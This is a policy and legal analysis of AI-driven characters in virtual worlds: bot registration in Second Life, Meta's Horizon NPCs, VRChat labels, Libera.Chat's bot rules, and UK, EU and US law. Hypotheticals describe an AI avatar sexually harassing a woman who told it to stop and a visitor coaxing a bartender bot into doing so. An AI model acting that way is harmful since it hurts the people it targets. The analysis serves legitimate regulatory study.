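Linden Lab held a town hall with residents on 18 April 2025, and SL Newser's *Town Hall On AI In Second Life Friday* (2025) lists "consent, and transparency with AI-driven characters" among the topics. *Sous les Oliviers in Second Life* (2025), a modemworld.me blog post about a virtual landscape, also summarises the meeting. One resident said that many people were uncomfortable talking to "counterfeit people" and asked how Linden Lab would help them tell when they were doing so. Another wanted an unavoidable notice on the profile of every scripted agent, whether or not it used AI. A third already had a language-model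 character in her café, marked as such in several ways, and some visitors came specially to talk to it.

Philip Rosedale, Second Life's founder, said marking was difficult because there was no easy automatic way to identify AI content and any tool for it might be obsolete in six months. Second Life also lets people join without identifying themselves, which makes it hard to pursue somebody who misuses AI. These points are fair, but they concern bots that their operators hide. Linden Lab could still have made existing declarations visible and tagged the characters on its own island.

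Rosedale said that Second Life was pseudonymous but not anonymous, and that somebody was responsible for anything that came out of an avatar. He didn't accept that Linden Lab was responsible, saying the company did not see itself as a creator of content. At the same meeting he mentioned a "crazy dream" of avatars that learn from their owners and stay in the world after the owners log out. Such avatars would make his principle harder to apply, because acquaintances couldn't tell which remarks the owner had made.

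### Tying each bot to a person

A user called Bumping Pixels, in *Revisions to the policy on scripted agents*, proposed a way to put a name to that somebody:

1. The bot's account asks to join a main account, the "botmaster", and the person who runs the main account confirms the link by email or on their account page.
2. The botmaster must have payment details on file and pass a short quiz on the terms of service.
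3. The operator states what the bot is for, such as moderating a region.
4. The bot's profile describes it as a scripted agent and links to the botmaster's profile.

A bot without a botmaster couldn't log in. Because both accounts have to agree, nobody could name a stranger as their bot's owner. Linden Lab would also have a list of each person's bots, which it needs to enforce the shared message limit or suspend all of an offender's bots together. Payment details make it more trouble to keep replacing accounts than free sign-up does, though they don't prove who somebody is.

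The stated purpose addresses a problem raised in the replies. One resident wanted every bot identified so she could block them all. Bumping Pixels pointed out that many bots do dull, useful jobs, and described one that only copied messages between a Second Life group and the chat service Discord. A person might reasonably accept that bot but refuse one that makes conversation, and a single label wouldn't distinguish the two.

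The public link to the botmaster is questionable because, although it lets people contact the operator quickly when a bot malfunctions, it also lets anyone who hates AI pester them. LambdaMOO's SamIAm case showed how far an angry complainant may go to reach the person behind a character. Linden Lab could instead keep the operator's identity private and put a contact button on the bot's profile that forwards messages to them. The operator would have to answer serious complaints within a set time or lose the right to run the bot.

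The scheme's biggest gap is that it restricts only accounts declared to be bots, so an operator can skip all four steps by signing in as an ordinary resident. Tina Ravenwood's 2026 proposal, *Official AI Agent Bridge for Second Life Avatars*, suggested a way to make registration attractive. Linden Lab would offer an official connection for outside AI systems, and account owners would choose what the AI could do, such as walk, chat or spend a limited sum. Owners could withdraw any permission at once and wouldn't have to give the AI service their password.

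Honest operators would have good reason to use an official connection, because it would be safer and probably easier than building their own. Ravenwood tested an existing AI avatar whose connection repeatedly timed out. It told her that it remembered people between visits, but the next day it couldn't recall anything specific from their conversation. If every AI connected officially, Linden Lab could label the avatar automatically, as the Character Designer did, and limit its movements and messages.

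Several residents wanted no more AI. One, Giskard Triellis, reported already seeing outside AI soliciting and scamming in Second Life and predicted that an official connection would bring more of it. Ravenwood replied that such AI could already get in and that the proposal would replace unsafe methods with controlled ones. She is right about honest operators, but scammers have no reason to switch, so Linden Lab would have to offer the official connection and also penalize the use of unofficial ones.

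### AI characters that Meta hosts

Horizon Worlds avoids much of this problem. In September 2025, after a trial with selected partners, Meta let all creators add language-model NPCs to their worlds. UploadVR's *Horizon Worlds Creators Can Now Add Scriptable Conversational AI NPCs* (2025) reports that only adults in the United States could talk to them. For everyone else, creators could write lines for the character to speak without using the model.

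The creator sets the character's backstory, instructions and guardrails, and Meta supplies the model, which was Llama 4 at launch. Meta therefore knows which characters are AI-driven and who made them, without requiring registration. It can also see the creator's instructions, so it has the information to tell a creator's fault from a fault in its own model. Meta has since shifted its work on Horizon from headsets to phones, but it designed these characters for both.

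It is less clear that visitors know when they are talking to an AI. Meta warns on a help page that the NPCs "may appear similar to other characters" and that people can interact with them like other players, but many visitors will never read it. Meta's *Meet the Newest GenAI Tools* gives the example of Fin, an AI shopkeeper in a fishing game, and few people would mistake a shopkeeper for another visitor. But UploadVR reports that Meta also recommends the NPCs for "social immersion", where a character that chats among the guests could easily fool people. Meta already knows which avatars are its NPCs, so it could easily put a tag over each one.

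According to its help page, Meta also counts anything a user says during a conversation with an NPC, and any background sounds, as a "voice interaction", even if the user speaks to the NPC by accident. Details of what Meta does with the sound are left to its privacy policy. The system could therefore pick up a remark to a friend, or a quarrel in the user's living room, as if the user had addressed it to the character. People need to know this before they come within earshot, so a tag over the character's head should also show when it is listening.

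Bozkir and Kasneci (2025), in *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents*, surveyed 1,036 people in Germany about talking to such agents through a headset. Participants were generally willing to use them but worried about privacy, security and trust. Their answers didn't differ detectably whether they were told their speech would be processed on the headset, on their own server or in a company's cloud. So telling people where their speech is processed may not reassure them much. But participants were judging a description, and might feel differently about a character that had just overheard them.

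### VRChat's decision against a label

VRChat considered labels in October 2026 for a different purpose. After users complained about low-effort AI-made worlds and misleading preview images, VRChat (2026) opened a week-long survey on 6 October about AI in making worlds and avatars. The company asked, among other things, whether anyone could detect the use of AI, whether creators would label their work honestly, and what would happen if people harassed those who did.

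The survey drew 21,595 responses. On 28 October, VRChat (2026) announced that 95% of respondents wanted some kind of label, though they disagreed about what it should cover. The survey gave eight example categories, and respondents chose 3,141 different combinations of labels for them. No combination got more than 10%.

People may disagree less than the number of combinations suggests. Yes-or-no answers for each of the eight categories would allow only 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so the survey must have offered finer choices. Two people who agreed on seven categories and differed slightly on the eighth would count as two combinations. VRChat's other findings are better evidence that people's views are mixed. Only 33% would deliberately avoid an "AI-assisted" world, and 37% of those who wrote comments said in some form that AI was fine as a tool if a person did the creative work.

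VRChat decided not to add an "AI-generated" label or a filter for AI content. It expected some creators to pass AI work off as their own, and it feared that users would hunt for signs of AI and harass creators, including some who had used none. Experienced creators had already told the company that they were afraid to show work made with AI. VRChat also expected labels to be hard to enforce, like its new rule against misleading preview images, which it had no automatic way to detect. It is still considering a "Human-authored" mark and a field for the tools used.

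All of this concerned AI-made content, not AI-run characters. A world made with AI may have no characters in it, and an AI character may wear an avatar modelled by hand. Anyone using VRChat's arguments against labelling AI characters therefore has to test them again first.

Labelling AI-driven avatars mostly avoids the problem of defining AI content, which can range from a translated menu to an entire world. An avatar is AI-driven if a program chooses its words or movements without a person approving them. Some cases are still awkward, such as a person who speaks for themselves while software generates their gestures. A rule could exclude those by requiring a label only when a program decides what the avatar says or where it goes.

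Operators may still lie, but hiding an AI character is harder than hiding the use of AI to build a world, because the operator has to keep up the lie for as long as the character runs, not just until the world is finished. VRChat could notice an account that talks for 20 hours without a break, but it would probably miss a bot that runs for an hour each evening.

The argument about sleuthing is stronger here. People already accuse each other of being bots, as the visitor to Castaway Cove did. In VRChat, someone with an unusual accent, a speech disability or a synthetic voice could face the accusation every day. But unmarked bots cause this suspicion, so refusing to label any bots doesn't reduce it. VRChat could discourage sleuthing by letting only operators and its own staff apply the label, and by treating public accusations as harassment. It already says it will punish people who harass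 creators over their tools.

Those who comply also risk harassment, because a tag would show mischievous visitors whom to provoke. The operator of Celeste AI, a character that is open about being an AI, already has to deal with people trying to break the bot. But abuse aimed at a labelled character mostly reaches a program, unlike abuse aimed at a labelled world, which reaches the person who made it. VRChat can preserve that difference by displaying the label and keeping the operator's name private.

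People also have much more to gain from knowing that an avatar is AI-driven than from knowing that AI drew a world's walls. Someone who believes that a person is listening may keep pleading with an avatar to stop, wasting time that they could spend leaving or reporting it. VRChat's reasons for rejecting a content label are sensible, but they don't justify leaving AI characters unmarked.

### Libera.Chat asks for permission first

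The strictest of these rules come from Libera.Chat, a text chat network for free and open-source software projects. It has no avatars, but its users gather in channels much as VRChat's users gather in rooms. It first published guidelines asking people to disclose their language-model bots and get permission from the operators who run the channel. In May 2026 its general meeting voted unanimously to make these guidelines binding policy.

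The full text appears in the minutes by moonmoon (2026), *Monthly General Meeting, May 2026*. Every bot must carry a clear label and some way to trace it to an administrator, who must be reachable on the network. People who aren't welcome as users can't run bots either. For bots that use language models, the policy goes further:

- Every channel counts as closed to them until an operator explicitly lets them in. Announcing that a bot is already there isn't enough.
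- A person has to ask for that permission. The bot can't ask, and the person can't have a language model write the request.
- The channel must tell its users that such bots may be present.
- The administrator, or another person who agrees to do it, must be in every channel that the bot joins.

The policy also addresses the Second Life resident's fear about the shop's bot. Administrators may be responsible for what a bot says even if they didn't cause it, and they will be if they have refused to use reasonable means to prevent abuse. People who provoke a bot, such as the stranger in the shop, may be responsible as well. A shopkeeper who had turned on the filters would have a good defence. But staff decide each case, so nobody can know in advance how they will divide the blame.

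Under another clause, which would be worth copying word for word, staff assume that a language-model bot might do anything its software allows, whatever its instructions forbid. If a virtual world adopted this clause, an operator whose character grabbed people couldn't defend it by pointing to a prompt that forbade grabbing, and would have to remove the character's ability to grab.

The duty to accompany the bot would also help in virtual worlds, since anyone the character bothered could turn to a person in the room. But it would rule out greeters that work through the night, one of the main uses for such characters. It may also achieve less than it seems to, because the policy requires only that a chat program under the accompanying person's control be connected to the channel, and that person could be asleep.

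Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that two months later people were still connecting OpenClaw and Hermes, two kinds of AI agent software, although the policies together forbade them. Several administrators had sent emails suggesting that they thought their software was exempt. Attendees decided not to name the forbidden programs because they expected operators, and the agents themselves, to conclude that any program missing from a list of examples was allowed.

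The minutes don't include the number of agents involved. They describe operators who write in and argue, who are easier to deal with than those who hide their bots and leave no emails. Still, even people who meant no harm misread a rule that the network had stated at length, so a virtual world should not expect a paragraph in its terms of service to be enough. Libera.Chat's *Frequently Asked Questions* now states the rule more bluntly, barring connections in which a language model could act without a human starting the action.

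In late November 2026 the network added a "bot mode" that lets a program mark itself as a bot to everyone, according to *New And Upcoming Features*, an announcement by a staff member who signs as She. Channels can now shut out marked bots automatically unless an operator has made an exception, and a marked bot that gets in can't speak until an operator allows it. The mark doesn't identify who is responsible for the bot, so the separate rule about administrators still matters.

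A program can't change its bot mode while it is in a channel. Virtual worlds could apply the same restriction to people who hand their avatars to an AI. The owner would have to leave the room and come back with the label on, so an AI couldn't take over from a person mid-conversation without the others knowing. A deceptive owner could skip this step, just as an operator can leave a bot unmarked on Libera.Chat. But the rule would let moderators remove an unlabelled AI character without first proving that anything it said was harassment.

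## A British police investigation and the law on virtual assault

A platform can remove an avatar and close its account, but that may have little effect on the person behind it, so some victims go to the police. In early January 2024, the Daily Mail reported that British officers were investigating an attack on the avatar of a girl under 16, apparently the first such investigation in the country.

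### The facts of the case

Police sources told the newspaper that the girl was playing an online game in a headset when several adult men sexually attacked her avatar. She had no physical injuries, but a senior officer said the emotional effects would last longer than physical ones. Context's *Rape in virtual reality* reports that Donna Jones, who chaired the association of elected police commissioners, confirmed that police had received a complaint the previous year and opened an inquiry.

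Few other details are public. The police did not name the force (PC Gamer, *UK police begin first-ever investigation into sexual assault in the metaverse*) or the platform (Brussels Signal, *UK launches first investigation into Metaverse 'virtual rape' case*, 2024). According to Farrant (2024), in *British police launch first investigation into virtual rape in metaverse*, the authorities kept details confidential to protect the child and feared that they might be unable to prosecute. The outcome remains unknown. Most reports say the girl was under 16, but others say she was 16.

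Officers also said she had suffered the same trauma as someone raped in the physical world. That may be true, but nobody outside the inquiry can check it.

An earlier case also ended without charges. McGlynn and Rigotti (2025) recount in *From Virtual Rape to Meta-rape* that Belgian police opened an investigation in 2007 after someone in Second Life took control of another user's avatar and simulated sex with it.

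*It wasn't a real rape* (2025), a study of 21 news outlets, found that journalists covering the British case were unsure whether to call the attack a rape and often contrasted it with "actual" rape. Some wanted the police to act, while others wanted better safety features from companies or closer supervision from parents. James Cleverly, then Home Secretary, defended the investigation on the radio, saying that it was easy to dismiss the attack as unreal but that a child had gone through sexual trauma.

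### Why sexual assault requires touching

In England and Wales, the Sexual Offences Act 2003 defines sexual assault as intentionally touching another person in a sexual way, without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. Rape requires penetration by the defendant's own body. When one avatar gropes another, the people controlling them may be hundreds of miles apart.

Kingsley Napley's *Policing the metaverse* (2024), an analysis by criminal lawyers, concludes that the Act is very unlikely to cover such conduct if courts read it literally. The lawyers consider solving this by giving avatars legal personality, so that one avatar could assault another. But that could also make theft or vandalism inside a game a real crime, and they expect judges to leave such a large change to Parliament.

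McGlynn, a law professor at Durham, and Rigotti, a researcher at Leiden, think the Act's existing wording may be enough. Under section 79(8), touching includes touching "with anything else" and "through anything", and courts have already applied this to touching through clothes or with an object. McGlynn and Rigotti argue that if a haptic device, which produces physical sensations, lets a woman feel what someone does to her avatar, that person has touched her through the avatar. A jury could then easily decide that touching the avatar's breasts was sexual.

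The argument that groping an avatar counts as touching its user depends heavily on the device. Context quotes a campaign researcher who found that her hand controllers vibrated when another user touched her avatar. So a man who gropes the avatar's chest may produce a buzz in the woman's palms. A court could call that touching through something, but then a caller who makes a phone vibrate in somebody's pocket has arguably touched them too. The argument would be much stronger if the woman wore a full-body suit that pressed on the place he had aimed at. Without any such device, the argument has no basis, however distressed the woman is.

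McGlynn and Rigotti still expect the authorities to resist their reading. The wording of the indecent exposure offence never required the exposure to be in person, yet the authorities consistently refused to apply it to cyberflashing, the sending of genital images online. Parliament eventually created a separate offence. The difficulty also arises outside England. Steffes, Zichler and colleagues (2025), in *Impact and consequences of sexual offences in the metaverse*, examine whether an act can be a sexual offence under German law without physical contact.

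### Other possible charges

The best charge in the 2024 case may have been sexual communication with a child, which Gregor Pryor, a media lawyer, suggested in TNW's *Why sexual assaults in the metaverse are so hard to prosecute* (2024). The offence doesn't require touching, but it protects only children under 16, so the uncertainty about the girl's age could decide the case. Prosecutors also have to prove that the adult sought sexual gratification and did not reasonably believe that she was 16 or over. A defendant might claim that he was only trolling and that he couldn't see her face, though the second claim would be harder to believe if she had been speaking.

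The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers threats, following and simulated groping, with or without physical contact. It requires a course of conduct, which normally means at least two occasions. Kingsley Napley's lawyers say these can follow each other quickly, but a single attack may not qualify, however bad. The defendant must also have known, or ought to have known, that he was harassing somebody. McGlynn and Rigotti worry that prosecutors will excuse defendants because so many people regard virtual harassment as trivial. That seems a smaller obstacle when the target has said "stop" and the defendant has carried on.

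A single incident might fall under section 127 of the Communications Act 2003, which makes it an offence to send a grossly offensive or indecent message over a public network, or to cause somebody else to send one. The section descends from a rule about telephone calls, much like the Californian law that LambdaMOO's residents considered using against Mr. Bungle. It would be a poor substitute for a sexual offence, because the penalties are low and the charge would be for an offensive message, while the woman is complaining of an assault.

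The newer offence of cyberflashing covers photographs and films of genitals, including computer-generated ones. Lawyers at Kingsley Napley think it might occasionally apply to a realistic avatar. The offence came into force on 31 January 2024, too late to cover the attack the girl reported in 2023.

### The case for "meta-rape"

McGlynn and Rigotti want to change the vocabulary as well as the law. They argue that "virtual rape" makes the harm sound imaginary, and they propose "meta-rape" for all non-consensual sexual conduct that people commit or experience through avatars in the metaverse, their term for immersive shared worlds. They mean it as an umbrella term and don't propose a crime of that name. They divide it into five categories:

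1. Sexual assault, meaning contact between avatars that the target may feel through a device.
2. Sexual harassment without contact, such as sexual gestures, threats, following somebody or blocking their way.
3. Image-based abuse, such as recording an assault and sharing it, or making sexual images of somebody's avatar.
4. Abuse specific to virtual worlds. It includes lingering near someone who has blocked you, passing through their avatar, hijacking it, or using an AI-generated double of them for sex.
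5. Forms that nobody has yet imagined. This category is deliberately empty.

They would apply existing law to the first two categories where possible. Image-abuse laws refer to images of a person, so they would need new provisions to cover avatars. For everything else, McGlynn has proposed a general offence of "intimate intrusion" that would apply equally in the street, on a phone or in a headset. She draws on a Swedish offence that punishes words or acts liable to violate a person's sexual integrity, and on a 2012 proposal in Hong Kong.

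McGlynn and Rigotti prefer this to the narrower offence of virtual sexual assault proposed by the legal writer Olivia Bellini, partly because Bellini would require proof of emotional harm. They are right to object to that requirement. Even the Würzburg researchers detected no effect on mood in a laboratory, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove one months later. The law of sexual assault doesn't require victims to show trauma, and it would be odd to demand this only of people attacked in VR.

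Some feminists oppose new offences because they think these mainly strengthen a punitive state. McGlynn and Rigotti reply that a criminal offence is an acknowledgement that victims were wronged, even if they never go to the police, and gives those who want a prosecution the chance of one. Legba's demand that the community toad Mr. Bungle had a similar purpose.

### Objections to the proposal

The weakest part of the proposal is the name. Under McGlynn and Rigotti's definition, a woman has experienced meta-rape if somebody deliberately walked through her avatar for sexual reasons. Many people would find that absurd, including some of the women. McGlynn and Rigotti point out that countries already define rape differently and that "rape culture" has long referred to much more than rape, but they concede that some victims may not recognise themselves in the word. In 2024 the coverage had already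 become an argument about whether the girl had "really" been raped, and a new term with "rape" in it would restart that argument every time. "Intimate intrusion" describes the wrong without this problem.

The broad offence has its own drawback, because people need to know in advance what is criminal. In VRChat, patting a stranger's head is friendly in some rooms and unwelcome in others, and newcomers often don't know the customs. Parliament could limit the offence to conduct that is plainly sexual or that continues after a refusal, which would match the rule of thumb Blackwell and colleagues heard from users.

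Proof is difficult under any of these laws. Most platforms keep no record of what happened, and David Hoppe, a lawyer quoted by Context, notes that investigators need a real name and address, which offenders can hide with software that disguises their location. If the offender is abroad, extradition is slow and rare. Figures from Greater Manchester Police (2026) give some idea of the problem. They cover rape and sexual assault records since 2021 tagged "metaverse", "Meta", "Roblox" or "Fortnite". Of 21 outcomes, three were a charge or another positive result, seven had no identified suspect, and five lacked sufficient evidence. The tags don't show that anyone attacked an avatar, and some of the records could concern people who met through Roblox and then in person.

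Critics of the 2024 investigation also objected that police time is scarce. Farrant cites the charity Rape Crisis England & Wales, which says police recorded 68,109 rapes in the year to June 2023 and that charges had followed in only 2.2% of cases. Scarce police time is a good reason not to investigate every rude gesture in VRChat, but a much weaker reason to ignore adults who seek out a child. Cleverly argued that such people might go on to commit worse offences in the physical world. He offered no evidence for this, but the police would have reason to identify the men even if attacking the avatar turned out not to be a crime.

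Others think that platforms can do more than the police. The criminologist Elena Martellozzo, interviewed in *‘A wake-up call’* (Donovan, 2024), compared safety features to a car's brakes, lights and seatbelts and complained that Meta added distance between avatars only after reports of abuse. Pryor told TNW that companies can't be expected to stop every harmful act. Both are right, because a default boundary protects people from offenders whom nobody will ever identify but can't stop a determined adult from opening another account. McGlynn and Rigotti themselves call criminal sanctions only one part of the response.

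### Who answers for an AI character

All these arguments assume that a person is acting through the avatar. McGlynn and Rigotti deliberately leave AI avatars aside, though they note that their definition could cover them. How English law would treat an AI character therefore mostly has to be inferred from the law's general rules.

Suppose an AI-driven avatar in a public room backs a woman into a corner, makes sexual remarks and puts its hands on her avatar's chest. She tells it to stop, but it carries on, and ten minutes later it finds her again and repeats everything. The program can't commit a crime, since courts can convict only people and organisations such as companies. Whether anyone has committed a crime therefore depends on what the people involved did and what they had in mind.

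In the first version, a man tells the character to pursue her. He is as responsible as if he had moved the avatar himself, because he is using the program as a tool. Harassment is the obvious charge because there were two occasions, and sexual assault remains possible if a court accepts the argument about touching. Using the program may even make him easier to convict. Someone who gropes an avatar using his own controls can say that he slipped or was joking, but a written instruction to follow a named woman and ignore her refusals is excellent evidence of intent. The police would need to get that instruction from his computer or from the company that supplies the model.

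In the second version, the operator has nobody particular in mind. He wants the character to flirt persistently, so he switches off the filters, gives it the ability to touch people and releases it without testing it. This recklessness isn't enough for sexual assault, which requires intentional touching. Harassment is a closer fit, because it is enough that he ought to have known the conduct was harassment. But he must also have pursued a course of conduct, and a court might doubt that he did so if he was asleep at the time. His position changes once someone complains, because leaving the character running unchanged is then a decision made with knowledge of the problem.

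The woman could sue him under the same Act, which allows damages for anxiety, and would have to meet only the lower civil standard of proof. An ordinary negligence claim would be harder, because courts generally award damages for a recognised psychiatric illness but not for distress alone.

In the third version, the creator asks for a friendly bartender, tests it and leaves the filters on, but the model produces the harassment anyway. Nobody has committed a crime, because nobody intended or should have expected the result. Any liability would be civil or regulatory. The woman in the example might have a claim against the company that supplied the tool. In the EU, a revised directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. It applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it covers psychological harm only if medically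 recognised. She would probably recover nothing under it, because most people who have an experience like hers are not diagnosed with a medical condition.

The creator's own responsibility should begin when he learns what happened, because he can no longer say that the result was unforeseen. LambdaMOO's advice on manners suggests a similar rule.

In the last version, another visitor coaxes the bartender into going after her. That visitor is in much the same position as the man who gave the instruction. If he did it once, section 127 fits quite well, because it covers causing an indecent message to be sent as well as sending one. If he was only trying to make the bartender swear and the bartender turned on a bystander, he resembles the reckless operator. The creator would answer mainly to the platform, unless he knew about the trick and left the character open to it. Without a record of what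 the visitor said, the police could easily mistake this version for the third.

Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a law firm's summary of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, explains that a company can now be guilty of any crime that a senior manager commits within their authority. The rule previously covered only certain economic crimes. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) marks some provisions as prospective, so parts of it may not yet be in force. The change matters if a senior manager decides, for profit, to keep a character that harasses people. It does not cover the third version, because no manager is guilty.

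### The UK's Online Safety Act

Regulation can deal with some cases that criminal law can't, because a platform may have duties even when the police have no suspect. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services on which users encounter one another's content to assess the risk of harm, take proportionate measures and make reporting easy. Its duties on illegal content have been in force since March 2025.

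Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains how the UK's communications regulator applies the Online Safety Act to AI. If users can create chatbots and share them with others, the Act regulates what the chatbots produce as user-generated content, like anything a person posts. The Act also covers services where several people talk to a chatbot at once.

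The letter doesn't mention virtual worlds, but VRChat and Horizon Worlds fit its description because people go there to meet other people. Its definition of content includes "other forms of data", which seems broad enough to cover an avatar's movements. So the Act should cover both a bot on a user account, such as Celeste AI, and a character a creator has built into a world. Characters that belong to the platform, such as Epic's Darth Vader, are a harder case. Under the Act, a bot can count as a user only if the provider doesn't control it, so Vader's lines may not be user-generated content, even though Fortnite as a whole is a regulated service.

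An AI character in a shared world is more likely to be covered by the Act than a private companion. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites, and it can't generate pornography. A version of Replika could meet all three conditions, but the same program in a VRChat room would fail the first because users there can also interact with each other.

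A platform must remove content to protect adults only if the content is illegal. Under the Act, platforms judging a bot's content must consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. This works for the man who directs the character at a woman. But if the creator of the friendly bartender meant no harm, its remarks may not be illegal content, and the platform could leave them up. Children have more protection, since platforms must also shield them from some harmful content that is legal.

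Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the Crime and Policing Act now lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content. That could bring in private companions and remove the doubt about characters such as Vader. But the power covers only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or facilitate serious listed offences, so a harmful remark that involves no offence might still not be covered.

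RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* describes a different approach. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, though the government was expected to oppose the change. Law firms' accounts of the final Act differ. Wiggin says it contains such an offence, while Osborne Clarke doesn't list one and says the Act only lays the groundwork for regulating AI services.

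### The EU's disclosure and platform rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act addresses deception by requiring providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. People must be told this clearly, no later than the first interaction, unless it is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Under the Act's timetable, this duty applies from 2 August 2026.

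The article isn't limited to text or private conversations, so it covers a character in a shared world. Darth Vader in Fortnite probably doesn't need a notice, since hardly any players would think they were talking to the real one. An avatar with an ordinary name that chats with guests at a party does need one. Each guest has their own first interaction with the avatar, so a message that appears when it enters the room won't reach guests who arrive later. A permanent tag over the avatar's head is probably the easiest way to comply.

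The provider is harder to identify. A hobbyist might connect a character to one company's language model and another company's voice, then run it on a third company's platform. If he puts the character into service under his own name, he is the most natural candidate, though a regulator will rarely think him worth pursuing. That is less of a problem when the platform supplies the tool, as Meta does in Horizon Worlds. Disclosure also has a limited purpose, since the article doesn't require the provider to stop a labelled character from harassing anyone.

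The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied fully since February 2024, covers online services that host content from their users. These services must let people report illegal content, act on the reports, and explain their decisions to users whose content they restrict. Larger platforms have further duties, and those with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create for society. McGlynn and Rigotti write that this Act and the British one "could extend to the metaverse".

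How the rules on hosting apply to an AI character depends on which part of the character is at issue. Hosting means storing information for users, and a platform clearly stores an operator's account, avatar and world, along with the character's instructions if it hosts the character. It is less clear that the rules cover speech that nobody stores. A woman could therefore report the character's profile or published persona with more confidence than something it said to her. What counts as illegal also depends on other laws, so this Act has the same gap as the British one when nobody meant any harm.

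### American laws on companion chatbots

Several American states regulate chatbots that act like friends or partners. Irvin, Bhargava and Knox (2026), in *AI Companion Legislation in the United States*, count twelve states with laws on AI chatbots by July 2026. All three are lawyers at Reed Smith, a firm with a video games practice, and they mostly stress the burden on developers.

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. According to *California SB 243*, a guide by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, the law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it is artificial. The operator must also have a procedure for dealing with users who express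 thoughts of suicide, and the law includes extra safeguards for minors.

California's SB 243 defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state (ETO, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). In a virtual world, the operator could be the person who runs the character, the company that runs the world, or both.

SB 243 excludes a video game chatbot that can only reply about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or, broadly, anything unrelated to the game. A shopkeeper in a fishing game could qualify for this exclusion. A VRChat bot that talks about whatever visitors bring up would not, even if VRChat counts as a video game. But the law covers such a bot only if it can sustain a relationship. Characters made with Fortnite's creator tool may fall outside the definition because the tool clears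 their memory after each round. A bot that harassed one stranger after another but remembered none of them would fall outside it too.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in phases from October 2026, has a similar definition and exclusion. It also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human. If the operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, it must take steps to prevent romantic or sexual interactions and manipulative techniques such as discouraging breaks or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Many of the Replika complaints describe this behaviour. New York and Nebraska have no exclusion for video games, so the same character could be exempt in one state and regulated in another.

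Irvin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an AI bartender in a virtual tavern that responds to anything players tell it, including their real troubles. They consider its status uncertain, but on the wording they quote, it seems fairly clearly outside the exclusion because it isn't limited to replies about the game. They also worry that a regulator might deny the exclusion to Darth Vader because Google and ElevenLabs supplied the technology. That reading seems strained, since licensed music in a game is still a feature of the game.

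For harassment, the larger weakness of these laws is that they concern a person's relationship with a chatbot, mainly the risks of self-harm, emotional dependence and mistaking a program for a person. They offer little beyond the notice to an adult who wants a character to stop making sexual remarks. The duties are also owed to the chatbot's users, and a woman who walks through a virtual tavern without speaking to the AI bartender may not count as a user, even if it follows her to the door.
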